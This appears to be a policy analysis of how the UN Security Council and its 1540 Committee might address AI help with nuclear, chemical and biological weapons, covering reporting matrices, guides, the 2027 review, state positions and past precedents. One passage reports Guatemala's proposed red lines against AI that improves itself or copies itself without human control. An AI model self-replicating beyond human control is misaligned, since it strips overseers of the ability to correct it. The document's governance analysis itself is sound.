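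Two more members raised the subject in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. Algeria's delegate said that AI and other rapid advances had increased the threat, and wanted to prevent misuse without hindering peaceful development. South Korea's delegate asked the Committee to consider whether its matrix template, last revised in 2017, still adequately covers emerging science and technology.

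At the next annual briefing, in March 2026, China was the only one of the 15 members to mention AI by name, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026). Panama, Colombia, Latvia and the United Kingdom spoke more generally about new or dual-use technologies. China listed AI with 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology, and said that all countries should strengthen their oversight to stop non-State actors from abusing these technologies. It also wanted the UN to be the main channel for developing global standards in these fields. But it opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation, so it might well accept general principles on AI and still resist adding AI models to control lists.

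These remarks are good evidence that AI is a legitimate topic in 1540 meetings, though Russia disputes that new technologies belong in the Committee's work. They are much weaker evidence of support for any particular step. Only South Korea referred to one of the Committee's tools, the template, and it asked a question about it without proposing new wording.

### National reports and the matrix

A state that has adopted AI rules can tell the Committee about them. In early 2026 the Committee wrote to all states to encourage reports and updates before the end of May, but states also send information at other times, as Laos did in mid-2025 (1540 Committee, *What's New?*, 2025).

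National laws, rather than the reports describing them, can fill all the gaps in Resolution 1540's coverage, at least within a state's own jurisdiction. A government can make it a crime to prepare an attack with a chatbot's help, require companies to watch for such use, put biological design tools on its control list, or require a safety assessment before a developer publishes a model's weights. Once a state reports these laws, other governments can copy them.

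The drawback is that states with rules are the most likely to report. Liberia's last national report was in 2013, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4 (June 2026)* (2026), and officials discussed revising it at a workshop this April. A government in that position has more basic information to update before it gets to its policy on AI models.

Adding AI to the matrix would at least mean that every state is assessed on the same questions. The 2017 template has fields for intangible transfers of technology, but none specifically for AI. The Committee would have to approve any new field, and the Group of Experts has already started updating the matrices for the 2027 review. If the template changed during the update, the experts would have to revisit finished matrices or leave some states with the old fields and others with the new. Neither option is attractive with six experts in post as of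 March 2026 and 193 states to cover. The Committee could instead add a short AI annex or wait until after the review.

A new field in the 1540 matrix would create no obligation, but it could influence governments that are drafting laws. *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), from the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank on strategic trade controls, describes the matrices as a useful reference for identifying the main elements of a control system. An official who finds a field on AI models in the matrix may reasonably conclude that a modern export law should cover them.

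Two questions show how much the Committee could learn this way:

- **Question A, on export controls:** Does national law require a licence to send abroad the weights of an AI model that could be used to design or produce a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon?
- **Question B, on domestic controls:** Does national law require companies that host AI models to check for attempts to get help with these weapons, and to act on what they find?

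Question A is a fairly modest extension of the existing field on intangible transfers. It is harder to get the Committee's 15 member governments to accept Question B, because the 2004 resolution does not clearly require such a law. A member could object that the Committee was inventing an obligation by asking about it.

Suppose a state answers Question A by citing an export-control act with an entry for model weights, and the Committee enters an "X". Other governments learn that the law exists and where to find it, but not whether the entry exempts open-weight models, whether anyone has applied for a licence, how officials would notice an unlicensed upload, or whether the state enforces the law. In mid-2025 the United States could probably have earned an "X" for its control on model weights, even though the Commerce Department had told its staff not to enforce it.

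Question B could mislead in the other direction. A state with no relevant law would get a blank even if its largest AI company voluntarily screened requests carefully, while a state whose law only tells companies to take "reasonable measures" would get an "X". A plotter would probably face fewer obstacles in the second state. A state with no AI companies might enter "NA", even though its residents use models hosted abroad. Since a blank may only mean missing information, counting the blanks would not reliably show how many states have no rules.

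Better drafting would fix some of these problems. Question A could have a second row on exemptions for published weights, and Question B could cover which authority checks compliance. Even crude answers would be useful, because the Committee has no systematic record of which states have AI rules relevant to Resolution 1540.

### The guide on export controls

The Committee adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide on 8 September 2025. The guide explains how a state can establish, develop, review and maintain the national export controls that paragraph 3(d) requires, but it does not add to that duty. It is clearly suited to a small trade ministry with no experience of licensing.

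The Council encouraged such guides in Resolution 2663, in November 2022, so the first one took two years and nine months. Disputes in the Committee probably account for some of the delay, since it had no agreed programme of work for much of that time. The guide's subject, export controls, was also contentious. A month before the guide's adoption, the US delegate accused China of blocking the Committee's 2025 programme with a false narrative about export controls and trade, which China denied. All 15 members still accepted the text, which is the best available evidence that they could accept one on AI.

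That evidence isn't very strong, though, because paragraph 3(d) explicitly requires export controls, so no member could argue that a guide about them exceeded the mandate. A guide on AI would be easiest to defend if it stayed close to the same paragraph. It could offer a sample control-list entry for biological design tools, explain how a catch-all rule applies when a foreign customer rents access to a model, and discuss whether published weights should count as information "in the public domain". A government that followed this advice would close the gap for firms that sell design tools abroad, and might narrow it for open-weight models.

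Such a guide would do less to address companies that unknowingly help a plotter. A guide explains how to carry out a duty, and Resolution 1540 does not clearly impose a duty in this case, so the drafters would be describing good practice more than explaining the law.

A second guide does not seem imminent. Laura Navalta, the disarmament expert at the British mission to the UN, who helped negotiate the Committee's 2026 programme, told UNODA's newsletter that its focus had shifted to using the finished guidance. UNODA has been presenting the export-control guide to organisations that train customs and licensing officials. The 2026 programme passed after a single draft, whereas six revisions had failed the year before. Navalta attributed this partly to "deliberately avoiding areas that could have led to disagreement". AI may be one of those areas, but the programme allows members to add agenda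 items and meet informally, so they can discuss an AI guide before anyone commits to writing it.

### What happened to the Counter-Terrorism Committee's principles

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which monitors how states carry out Resolution 1373, has already tried to write guidance on new technologies. It is a good comparison for the 1540 Committee because the same 15 governments sit on both and decide by the same rule.

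In October 2022 the Counter-Terrorism Committee held a special meeting in Mumbai and New Delhi and adopted the Delhi Declaration, in which it announced plans for non-binding guiding principles. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes three themes: drones, new payment and fundraising methods, and information and communications technology, including the internet and social media. The committee's permanent expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, consulted UN agencies, regional organisations, companies and academics on each theme.

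The Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones came first, in December 2023, about 14 months after the meeting. They advise states on addressing the drone threat in national strategies and laws, detecting drones and exchanging information. The Algeria Guiding Principles on financial technology followed in January 2025, about 26 months after the meeting. They cover online payments, crowdfunding and virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. They impose no legal obligations, according to a footnote in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 9 January 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025).

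The third set, on information and communications technology, was still missing in March 2026, 41 months after the Delhi meeting. Security Council Report suggests this is because the subject is politically sensitive and there are fewer developed international standards to build on. The drafters could draw on the work of the International Civil Aviation Organization for drones. For finance, they could use the standards against money laundering and terrorist financing set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body.

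There is no sign that the Counter-Terrorism Committee has since adopted the third set. The United Nations' page on the principles lists only the drone and finance texts as products of the Delhi Declaration. Agreement on counter-terrorism has not become easier either. Saul's *A House Divided* (2026) recounts that on 1 July 2026 the General Assembly had to vote on its regular counter-terrorism resolution for the first time in 20 years, and could agree only to roll over the 2023 text. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council was preparing in September to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over naming particular groups and new language on technology.

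AI assistance with weapons resembles the missing third theme more than the two finished ones. It involves general-purpose software, privately owned services and disputes about how far states should control information. No body like the Financial Action Task Force sets global rules for testing or restricting AI models. The Australia Group's lists partly fill this gap for biology and chemistry, but most countries are not members, and at the March 2026 meeting Pakistan warned against export-control regimes becoming "exclusive syndicates". The 14 months for drones would therefore be a misleading forecast for AI.

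Existing standards also do not guarantee that states follow the guidance. The finance principles cite a finding that 75% of the 130 jurisdictions evaluated complied only partially or not at all with the Task Force's rules on virtual assets.

Guiding principles would still have one advantage over a technical guide, because their drafters could recommend good practice without claiming that Resolution 1540 already requires it. The drafters could therefore directly address companies that help unknowingly and developers of open-weight models. They might recommend that developers test models for weapons-related abilities before release, limit access to the most capable biological tools, and report suspicious users to the authorities. The Council has expressly invited the 1540 Committee to write guides, but not principles of this kind, and a member that opposed the content could object on that ground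 too.

### The 2027 comprehensive review

The Committee is preparing the review under the modalities paper, a plan it adopted in December 2025. The work begins with the matrices, which hold information on each state and which the experts are updating in 2026. The Committee's chair described this information as the basis of the review (1540 Committee, 2025). The Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Council in March that public consultations would follow in 2027.

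Under this order of work, the review will have little information on national AI measures unless states volunteer it, because the template has no questions about AI. Members who want an AI recommendation would then have to argue from the general threat, and opponents could point out that hardly any state had reported a need for one. The consultations are the best remaining chance to collect this information, since governments can describe their AI rules there without waiting for a new template.

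Preparations for the review have continued since March, with no obvious move toward including AI. The end-of-May date for national updates has passed, and on 29 June the Group of Experts briefed UNODA's director, Adedeji Ebo, on the review. The Committee still seems to have had no chair in April, when Bahrain's ambassador, the Council's president that month, gave the closing remarks at a workshop in Costa Rica. The 2026 programme also allows extra time for translation, because of UN staff cuts, and for vacancies among the experts. A proposal on AI would probably have to be ready well before the December 2027 deadline.

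Most of the recent work on AI has taken place outside the Committee. UNODA and a group of British universities started a project on emerging technology and Resolution 1540 in September 2025, as UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) reports. At the project's symposium in June 2026, researchers discussed AI, intangible transfers and services that let customers rent a capability online, and presented proposals for articles. These articles could give the review some developed ideas, but they have no official standing, and some members may be wary of their British origin. UNODA is also looking for funding for an AI tool that would help officials identify controlled items, so AI could enter the 1540 system as an aid to export control before the Committee agrees on anything about its risks.

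In its March statement, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government called the review "our opportunity to develop clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution". The Committee could recommend a new matrix template or a guide on AI, but it can already adopt both without a review. The review is more useful for recommending steps that only the Council can take, such as confirming that AI falls within the Committee's mandate or changing what counts as a related material. The Council has endorsed earlier reviews in later resolutions. Endorsement would give an AI recommendation more political weight, but the recommendation would bind states only if the Council turned it into a decision.

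### A supplementary resolution

Within the 1540 system, only a supplementary resolution could close the gaps for all states at once. The Council could adopt one at any time, but the natural times to do so are the end of the review in 2027 and the renewal of the Committee's mandate in 2032. Formal negotiations might be short, as they were for Resolution 2663, but the permanent members would have to agree first, and they could demand other changes in return.

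To have much effect, the new text would need several separate provisions:

- On early plotting, the Council could decide that states must criminalise serious preparation for making one of these weapons, including preparation with AI assistance.
- On companies that help unknowingly, it could require states to make developers of sufficiently capable models test them, restrict dangerous uses and report suspected plots.
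- On specialised tools, it could treat certain biological design models as related materials whether or not a control list covers them.
- On open-weight models, it could require a risk assessment before publication.

The definitions in Resolution 1540 apply only within that resolution, so the Council would have to state explicitly in a new one that its wider definition of related materials also governs the duties in paragraph 3 of the 2004 text. The Council would also have to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the American rule, would be easy to check but would miss small biological design tools. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover them, but many governments could not test models' capabilities themselves.

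The Council could also adopt a more modest supplementary resolution that creates no new duties for states and only instructs the 1540 Committee to add AI to the matrix and prepare a guide. This would not fill any of the legal gaps by itself, and it would have to pass the same vote as a binding text. But once it passed, members could no longer plausibly argue that AI was outside the Committee's mandate, though they could still object to a particular matrix question or a paragraph of the guide.

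## What would a separate AI resolution involve?

A separate AI resolution could contain much the same duties as a supplementary resolution, but the Council would also need to name the threat, define its terms and decide who tracks implementation. A supplementary resolution could take all of this from Resolution 1540. A separate one would not be tied to the 2004 definition of related materials, which depends on control lists. Nobody seems to have published a draft. The closest thing to a proposal is one sentence in a Moroccan statement from September 2025. The Council's work on AI so far consists mostly of meetings, along with a presidential statement on science and, since November 2026, an informal expert group.

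### Naming the threat

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Council determine that a threat to the peace exists and decide what to do about it. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, and Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Drafters usually express this in a preamble line that names the threat, followed by the words "acting under Chapter VII".

For AI, that line could take at least three forms:

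- The Council could recall its 2004 finding that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace, and add that AI assistance makes this threat worse.
- It could find that non-State actors' misuse of AI to make these weapons is a threat in itself.
- It could find that the spread of advanced AI is a threat.

Recalling the 2004 finding would be enough for a resolution about these weapons alone, because the Council can take new measures against a threat it has already identified. It would also spare members an argument about how much AI helps a novice. A new finding on AI misuse would carry more symbolic weight, but sceptical members could ask for evidence, and studies of uplift have had mixed results. This is mainly a political problem, because Article 39 sets no standard of proof and a threat can exist even if the harm never occurs.

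A finding against advanced AI as such would be very hard to agree on. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, India's delegate said that states should avoid stigmatising technologies and must not restrict access to them for development, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*. Indonesia and Kenya also supported fair access.

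The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in September 2026, lists Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It argues that the Council has hardly worked out when AI amounts to a threat to peace, and that it is hard to establish with existing mechanisms who is responsible for AI-enabled harm. Both criticisms are fair for targeting software or disinformation, where the Council has to react to a disputed act. They matter less for a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, which would impose duties on every state in advance, so the Council would not have to attribute an attack to anyone.

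### How scope changes the overlap with Resolution 1540

A broad AI resolution would overlap less with Resolution 1540 than a narrow one, but it would be harder to negotiate.

**A separate resolution limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons** would have the same purpose as Resolution 1540 and could easily repeat some of its duties. Resolution 1540 already requires states to punish a person who knowingly uses a chatbot to help a chemical weapons plot. If the Council restated this duty in new words, parliaments would have to guess whether the differences mattered. The drafters could avoid this by leaving knowing help to Resolution 1540 and covering only the gaps, such as companies that help unknowingly and developers who publish open-weight models. They would probably also add a clause saying that nothing in the new text alters Resolution 1540, much as paragraph 5 of that resolution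 protects the weapons treaties. The new resolution would differ from a supplementary one mainly in its definitions and in who follows it up.

**These weapons and serious cyberattacks.** Resolution 1540 does not cover cyberattacks, so this part of the text would be new. The practical argument for including them is that the same safeguards can serve both purposes. A developer that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge can also test its hacking skills, and one monitoring system can flag both kinds of request. There is also more evidence of AI's role in cyberattacks than in these weapons. According to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, Yoshua Bengio told the Council in 2025 that AI was already facilitating cyberattacks and could help with chemical and biological weapons.

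The politics of cyber are worse, though, because the General Assembly has its own permanent forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism, and states disagree about what the subject includes. According to Security Council Report, some states prefer the term "information security", which covers online content and influence operations as well as attacks on computer systems. A paragraph about AI-enabled hacking could therefore turn into a negotiation about how far governments may control speech.

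A separate resolution could cover **any dangerous AI capability in the hands of terrorists**, which is roughly the scope Morocco suggested. Only a small part of this would overlap with Resolution 1540, and much of the rest would overlap with the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions. Panama's foreign minister said in the 2025 debate that extremist groups already use AI to radicalise, recruit and raise money.

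A separate AI resolution would be difficult to draft because it would have to define what terrorists must not have. Resolution 1540 can ban non-State actors from holding nerve agents because hardly any of them have a lawful use for one. AI has many lawful uses, and David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that every diplomat, peacebuilder and terrorist now carries "superhuman expertise in our smartphones". A ban would therefore have to specify particular capabilities or uses, and those related to weapons of mass destruction would be the easiest to define.

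A resolution on **AI and security in general, including military AI,** would have the smallest overlap with Resolution 1540, which is about non-State actors, while military AI mostly involves governments. The NYU Center expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist rules on it. Including military AI would therefore put the weapons provisions at risk to address a different problem.

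### What the new duties might be

The duties described above for a supplementary resolution, such as testing capable models before release, could go into a separate text with little change. The Council could also add duties that don't obviously fit the 2004 framework. It could require states to make developers protect unpublished model weights from theft, whether or not a control list covers them. It could require cloud companies to check who is renting enough computing power to train a very capable model. And when a government learns of a suspected plot from an AI company, the Council could require it to warn the country where the user lives.

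The drafters would also need to specify what each state must do. Suppose a plotter in one country uses a chatbot that a company in a second country runs on servers in a third. The company's home government is best placed to require testing and monitoring, and the plotter's government has to investigate and prosecute. The state with the servers may know nothing about the company or the plotter. Resolution 1540 largely leaves such questions to national law. This works tolerably well for goods that customs officers can stop at a border, but with an AI service, all three governments could fail to act because each expects another to do so.

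The burden would be very uneven. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said in the 2025 debate that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. Most states would therefore have to amend their criminal codes and write a report, while the United States and China would have to regulate some of their most valuable companies. Both can veto the text. The Council could soften the duties by again asking only for "appropriate effective" measures, but this would give wide discretion to the two states with the most to regulate.

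Any technical threshold would also go out of date. The Council could put thresholds in an annex and have a committee update it, or require a review every two years or so. If the committee used the no-objection procedure, a single member could keep an obsolete threshold in force.

### Three designs for follow-up

A new resolution could impose duties without creating a committee, because duties under Chapter VII bind states whether or not anyone monitors them. The Council could also set up a body that only studies AI, without imposing any duties, since Article 29 of the Charter allows it to create whatever subsidiary bodies it considers necessary. People tend to treat these as a single decision because Resolution 1540 created both the duties and the Committee in 2004.

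There are three main ways to follow up a separate AI resolution:

| | New committee | 1540 Committee | Secretariat reports or informal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter basis | Article 29 | Article 29, with a wider mandate for an existing body | Article 98 for reports; an informal group needs no specific article |
| Chair | Probably an elected member's ambassador | The 1540 Committee's chair | None for reports; one or more willing members for a group |
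| Experts | A new panel | Extra AI posts in the Group of Experts | UN staff and invited specialists |
| Budget | A new item for the General Assembly to approve | An increase in an existing item | Little or none |
| End date | The Council sets one and can renew it | November 2032, unless the Council sets another | The Council sets a reporting period; a group can lapse at any time |

A new committee makes most sense for a wide resolution, since cyberattacks and terrorist recruitment are far from the 1540 Committee's work. It would need a chair, working rules, a reporting template and a panel of experts before it could examine national reports, and setting these up would probably take a year or more. By custom it would have the same 15 members as the Council, and they would probably choose the no-objection procedure again. The members would also have to agree on the committee's lifespan. A short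 first mandate, like the two years the Council gave the 1540 Committee, would reassure sceptics but make it harder to recruit good specialists.

Assigning the resolution to the 1540 Committee would work only if the scope is narrow. The Council would have to specify whether AI duties go into the existing matrix or a separate one, and whether the Group of Experts gets new posts for them. It should also specify whether the 2027 comprehensive review covers them, because members could otherwise argue about this for months. The AI duties would still have their own legal basis, so the Council could move them elsewhere without amending the 2004 text if the arrangement failed.

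The lightest design relies on Article 98, under which the Secretary-General performs the functions the Council entrusts to them. The Council could ask for a yearly report on how states are carrying out the AI duties. In 2025, Slovenia's president asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security, a looser arrangement than a yearly report on states' compliance.

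The Secretariat could draw on two existing UN bodies. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms of a 40-member scientific panel on AI that reports every year, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which had been running for six months in November, according to UNIDIR (2026). Neither works for the Council, but both could brief it. This design lacks a body of governments that can ask another government why it has not reported.

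### What states have proposed

Morocco made its suggestion on 24 September 2025, in a statement an official read for its foreign minister, Nasser Bourita. According to the transcript, Morocco said the Council "could consider a similar approach to that of its Resolution 1540" for AI capabilities that might fall into the hands of terrorist groups and non-State actors.

Morocco's wording is cautious. It did not ask for a resolution or a committee, or say which AI capabilities it meant. Moho Amer (2025), in *Nasser Bourita Calls for the Responsible Use of AI*, reported that Bourita "urged" the UN and its member states to consider a framework inspired by Resolution 1540, which is stronger than the transcript. Morocco also compared AI to the weapons themselves, as something to keep out of the wrong hands, which is different from stopping AI from helping people make weapons. Taken literally, Morocco's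 idea would be a much bigger project, because terrorists can download open-weight models as easily as anyone else.

Still, Morocco, which made the suggestion, has experience with the issue. It hosted the first global conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2024, and the OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI three months later.

Guatemala addressed AI assistance with weapons more directly. Its foreign minister said the Council could consider three red lines for AI development: "assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction", AI that improves itself, and AI that copies itself without human control. The day before, Bengio had told the Council that more than 200 experts and public figures, including himself, were calling for international red lines. Guatemala's version would apply to all AI developers, so it would go beyond non-State actors who want weapons.

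Other states concentrated on institutions or penalties. Burundi recommended an international expert mechanism on the risks that AI poses to peace and security. Cambodia wanted a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General. Lithuania called for targeted sanctions on those who misuse AI to threaten global peace. Such sanctions would need a way to list individuals, which the 1540 Committee has never had. El Salvador asked the Council to consider how it could address malicious uses of AI within its existing bodies and mandates, according to the United Nations' *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council*.

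None of these six states was on the Council at the time, and none has joined since. Under the Council's rules, a non-member that takes part in a meeting can submit a draft resolution, but the Council votes on it only if a member asks. The proposals therefore need a Council member to sponsor them, and Latvia might do so. It said in the debate that once on the Council it would press AI as an urgent issue, and that it wanted to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals. Latvia took its seat in January 2026 but has not publicly proposed a resolution.

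### Where Council members stand

In recent years, the Council seems to have adopted only one formal text on technology, a presidential statement. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*, a list of selected documents, contains that statement and several meeting records but no resolution. In the statement, which Switzerland drafted and the Council adopted in October 2024, the Council promised to consider scientific advances more systematically but did not ask AI companies or the governments that regulate them to do anything.

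Members disagree about whether the Council should go further. At the Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's delegate questioned whether it should discuss the subject at all. According to Security Council Report, Russia has since said that it does not want the Council to pre-empt other forums, notably those on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. This objection is weaker for AI assistance with weapons, which neither of those forums was set up to address. The Council also cannot count on other forums to act. A push by around 100 countries in Geneva to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons failed in November 2026, according to Global Issues.

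The American objection is broader. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But a day earlier President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. Together, the statements suggest that Washington might consider a resolution it could describe as a non-proliferation measure, but would almost certainly reject one it saw as a general law for AI companies.

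China wants the UN to lead on standards for new technologies, but it also has a plan for a world AI cooperation organisation, which Belarus praised in the 2025 debate. China may prefer to develop rules there, where it would have more influence over the agenda than in a Council where four other members have vetoes.

Brazil's delegate said that the General Assembly "remains the appropriate forum" for international policymaking on AI, a common view among states that, like Brazil, are not on the Council. India likewise wanted states to settle disarmament questions in inclusive forums. Both countries would have to carry out a Council resolution even though they cannot block one.

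The supporters have so far chosen mild language. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement recalling the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promising to "remain seized of the implications of AI", but they took no position on how to govern it. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks this ambiguity was useful because it lets interested members follow the subject without a fight over jurisdiction. It also shows how little even the willing members had agreed on. Three months earlier, Greece's prime minister had urged the Council to "govern the age of AI", according to the United Nations press summary, but the joint statement contained nothing as ambitious. Slovenia has since left the Council, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so only France will remain of the four.

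The Council has discussed technology repeatedly in 2026. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. On 11 September it marked the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, and Global Issues reported that briefers would focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. If members struggled to agree on the technology language in that meeting's non-binding presidential statement, they will likely find it harder to agree on binding duties for AI developers.

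The most recent debate, on 24 November, was about AI and drones in war. Secretary-General António Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. The debate does not seem to have led to a resolution.

### Can existing tools replace a new resolution?

The NYU Center argues that a dedicated AI body, or even a new item on the Council's agenda, would require more agreement among the permanent members than there is now. It recommends that the Council adapt its existing tools by holding recurring briefings, using its expert panels more and paying closer attention to AI in country cases. It suggests that using AI to improve the Council's own work in conflict prevention and peacekeeping may be the least contested place to start.

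This is convincing as a political judgment, but the Charter does not require such agreement to create a body. The great powers agreed in 1945 that setting up subsidiary bodies is a procedural matter, on which they have no veto. The Council relied on this in 1959 to create a subcommittee on Laos over Soviet opposition. Nine members could in theory do the same for a committee that only studies AI. But this would be a poor start, because if the committee worked by the no-objection procedure, the permanent member that had lost the vote could block everything the committee tried to do. A resolution that imposed duties on states could still be vetoed.

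The NYU Center's argument is also about new bodies, and two of the three designs above do not need one. A member could accept new duties but refuse to pay for a committee. This probably helps only a little, because the United States and Russia object to the Council making rules on AI, no matter who follows up on them.

In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended an alternative, an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, because divisions among the permanent members had limited agreement on formal texts. A group matching that description first met on 18 November. This is good evidence that the Council can organise itself informally on technology even while its members disagree about formal action.

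But neither the group nor the NYU Center's adaptations can create a duty. If a company's chatbot unknowingly helps a plotter, an expert group can discuss the case, invite the company to speak and describe what other countries require, but only a binding text can oblige the company's government to require anything. So there is still a case for a new resolution, despite both arguments.

How much those gaps matter depends on where dangerous models come from. As long as the leading developers are in a few countries, good laws there would cover most of the hosted models that people use anywhere, and a universal duty would add little. It would add more if capable open-weight models and biological design tools came from many countries, because a developer could then move to wherever the rules were weakest.

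The informal group could still make a resolution easier to write. Members could use it to hear evidence on AI assistance and try out definitions before any government has to vote. Security Council Report also recommends that the Secretariat keep an aide-memoire, a running record of the technology language the Council has agreed on. Diplomats reuse agreed language whenever they can, so a sentence on AI and non-State actors that the Council accepted in one text could later appear in a binding one.

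## What did the Council do when it faced similar choices?

At least six times between 2004 and 2016, a threat grew beyond an existing Security Council mandate. In three of these cases the Council created a new body, even though an existing committee was available, and in the other three it gave more work to an existing one.

| Case | What already existed | What the Council chose | Main reason | What followed |
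|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 (April 2004) | Resolution 1373 and the Counter-Terrorism Committee | New duties and a new committee | Traffickers as well as terrorists | Nearly universal reporting, slow guidance |
| Resolution 1566 (October 2004) | The same committee, and a sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Taliban | A working group to make recommendations | Terrorists who were not on the list | Three reports, the last in 2010 |
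| Resolutions 1988 and 1989 (June 2011) | One sanctions committee for both groups | Two committees sharing one expert team | Afghan reconciliation | Quick removals from the Taliban list |
| Resolution 2178 (September 2014) | Resolution 1373 and the Counter-Terrorism Committee | New duties, same committee | Foreign fighters joining ISIL and similar groups | More binding duties in 2017 |
| Resolution 2253 (December 2015) | The Al-Qaida sanctions regime | A wider regime, same committee | ISIL had split from Al-Qaida | No new names for a time in 2023 and 2024 |
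| Resolution 2325 (December 2016) | The 1540 framework | New guidance, same committee | The 2016 review | A revised matrix in 2017 |

All seven resolutions passed unanimously.

### Why Resolution 1540 got its own committee

Before the Council adopted Resolution 1540, it had already noted a close connection between terrorism and the illegal movement of nuclear, chemical and biological materials, as Chatham House points out. It did so in *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, which it passed unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 9/11 attacks. The same resolution created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which could in principle have taken on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons too.

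Supporters of a new body treated the Counter-Terrorism Committee as a model. Merav Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) traces the idea to early 2003, when Britain circulated an informal paper within the European Union on that committee's lessons for building consensus. A proposal for a "Counter-Proliferation Committee" won general support there.

The Council probably kept the two apart because Resolution 1373 is about terrorism, and not all proliferation is terrorism. In the preamble to Resolution 1540, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Council mentioned the people to whom Resolution 1373 applies, so it knew that the two texts overlapped. But in a separate line it called illicit trafficking "a new dimension" of proliferation. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that less than three months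 before the vote, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had confessed on television to running a sales network that supported states' nuclear programmes. Khan's customers were governments, and a terrorism committee would have had trouble justifying an investigation of them.

The work also needed different specialists, since someone who can trace terrorist money may not know how to license chemical exports or account for nuclear material. In December 2004 the 1540 Committee told the Council that its subject had "an added degree of both complexity and sensitivity" compared with the work of similar bodies, according to the UN Security Council record. The committee said this eight months after the Council decided to create it, so the statement is better evidence of how members saw the new committee than of why they had created it.

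Timing may also have helped. In early 2004 the Counter-Terrorism Committee was in the middle of an overhaul. UN News' *Security Council hears proposal to revitalize UN Counter-Terrorism Committee* reports that its chairman, Inocencio Arias of Spain, told the Council that the committee's procedures and structures needed reconsidering. In March the Council created the committee's permanent expert staff. Adding a large new subject a month later would have been awkward, though this is an inference from the dates, not a reason members gave.

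According to the UN Security Council record, one delegate at the adoption meeting said that a committee of all 15 Council members, deciding unanimously, was states' "best guarantee of the dispassionate implementation" of the resolution. This argument supports full membership and unanimous decisions more than it supports a separate body, since the Counter-Terrorism Committee had the same members and also worked by consensus.

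The new committee was good at getting states to report. After the Council renewed the committee's mandate in April 2011, Harvey wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, that it had collected reports from more than 160 countries, although many dated from 2004 and some lacked detail. The committee was much more reluctant to judge the reports. According to the Arms Control Association, it published only global totals, such as the number of states that prohibit production of a weapon, and avoided assessing individual states. At the UN Security Council's *6457th meeting* (2010), the committee's chair, Claude Heller of Mexico, said that biological weapons were the subject of the fewest national measures. This matters for AI because the evidence that AI systems can help people make weapons is stronger for biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

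Expert support and guidance came late. The Council formalised the Group of Experts only in 2011, seven years after creating the Committee. In the same resolution, it asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, an objective the Stimson Center described as "not achieved". The Committee adopted its first guide in September 2025, more than 14 years after the request.

### The Taliban and Al-Qaida lists

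The Council expanded its main terrorism sanctions regime, later split it, and then expanded it again. It first imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999, under Resolution 1267, and extended them to Osama bin Laden and his associates a year later. A committee kept a single list of people and groups, and states had to freeze the assets of those listed, stop them from travelling and deny them weapons.

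On 17 June 2011 the Council split its sanctions regime for Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Resolution 1988 gave the Taliban names their own committee, and Resolution 1989 left the Al-Qaida names with the old one. The Afghan government was trying to win over Taliban members, and the Council set out how those who renounced violence, broke with Al-Qaida and accepted the Afghan constitution could come off the list. This would have been harder to offer while Al-Qaida was on the same list under the same rules.

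Within a month, the new committee removed 14 former Taliban figures from the list it had inherited, including some members of the Afghan government's peace council. It could act this fast because it already had the list and because the old committee's team of experts now served both committees. An AI committee would inherit no such list, but the Council could have the Group of Experts serve both the 1540 Committee and a separate AI committee, which would avoid some of the cost of a new panel.

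The Council also changed how the Al-Qaida committee removes names from its sanctions list. Austria's ambassador, Thomas Mayr-Harting, who had chaired the committee before it was split, argued in 2010 for removing names by majority vote, according to the UN Security Council record. Resolution 1989 made a smaller change. If an independent ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council, so a single objection within the committee is no longer enough to keep the name on.

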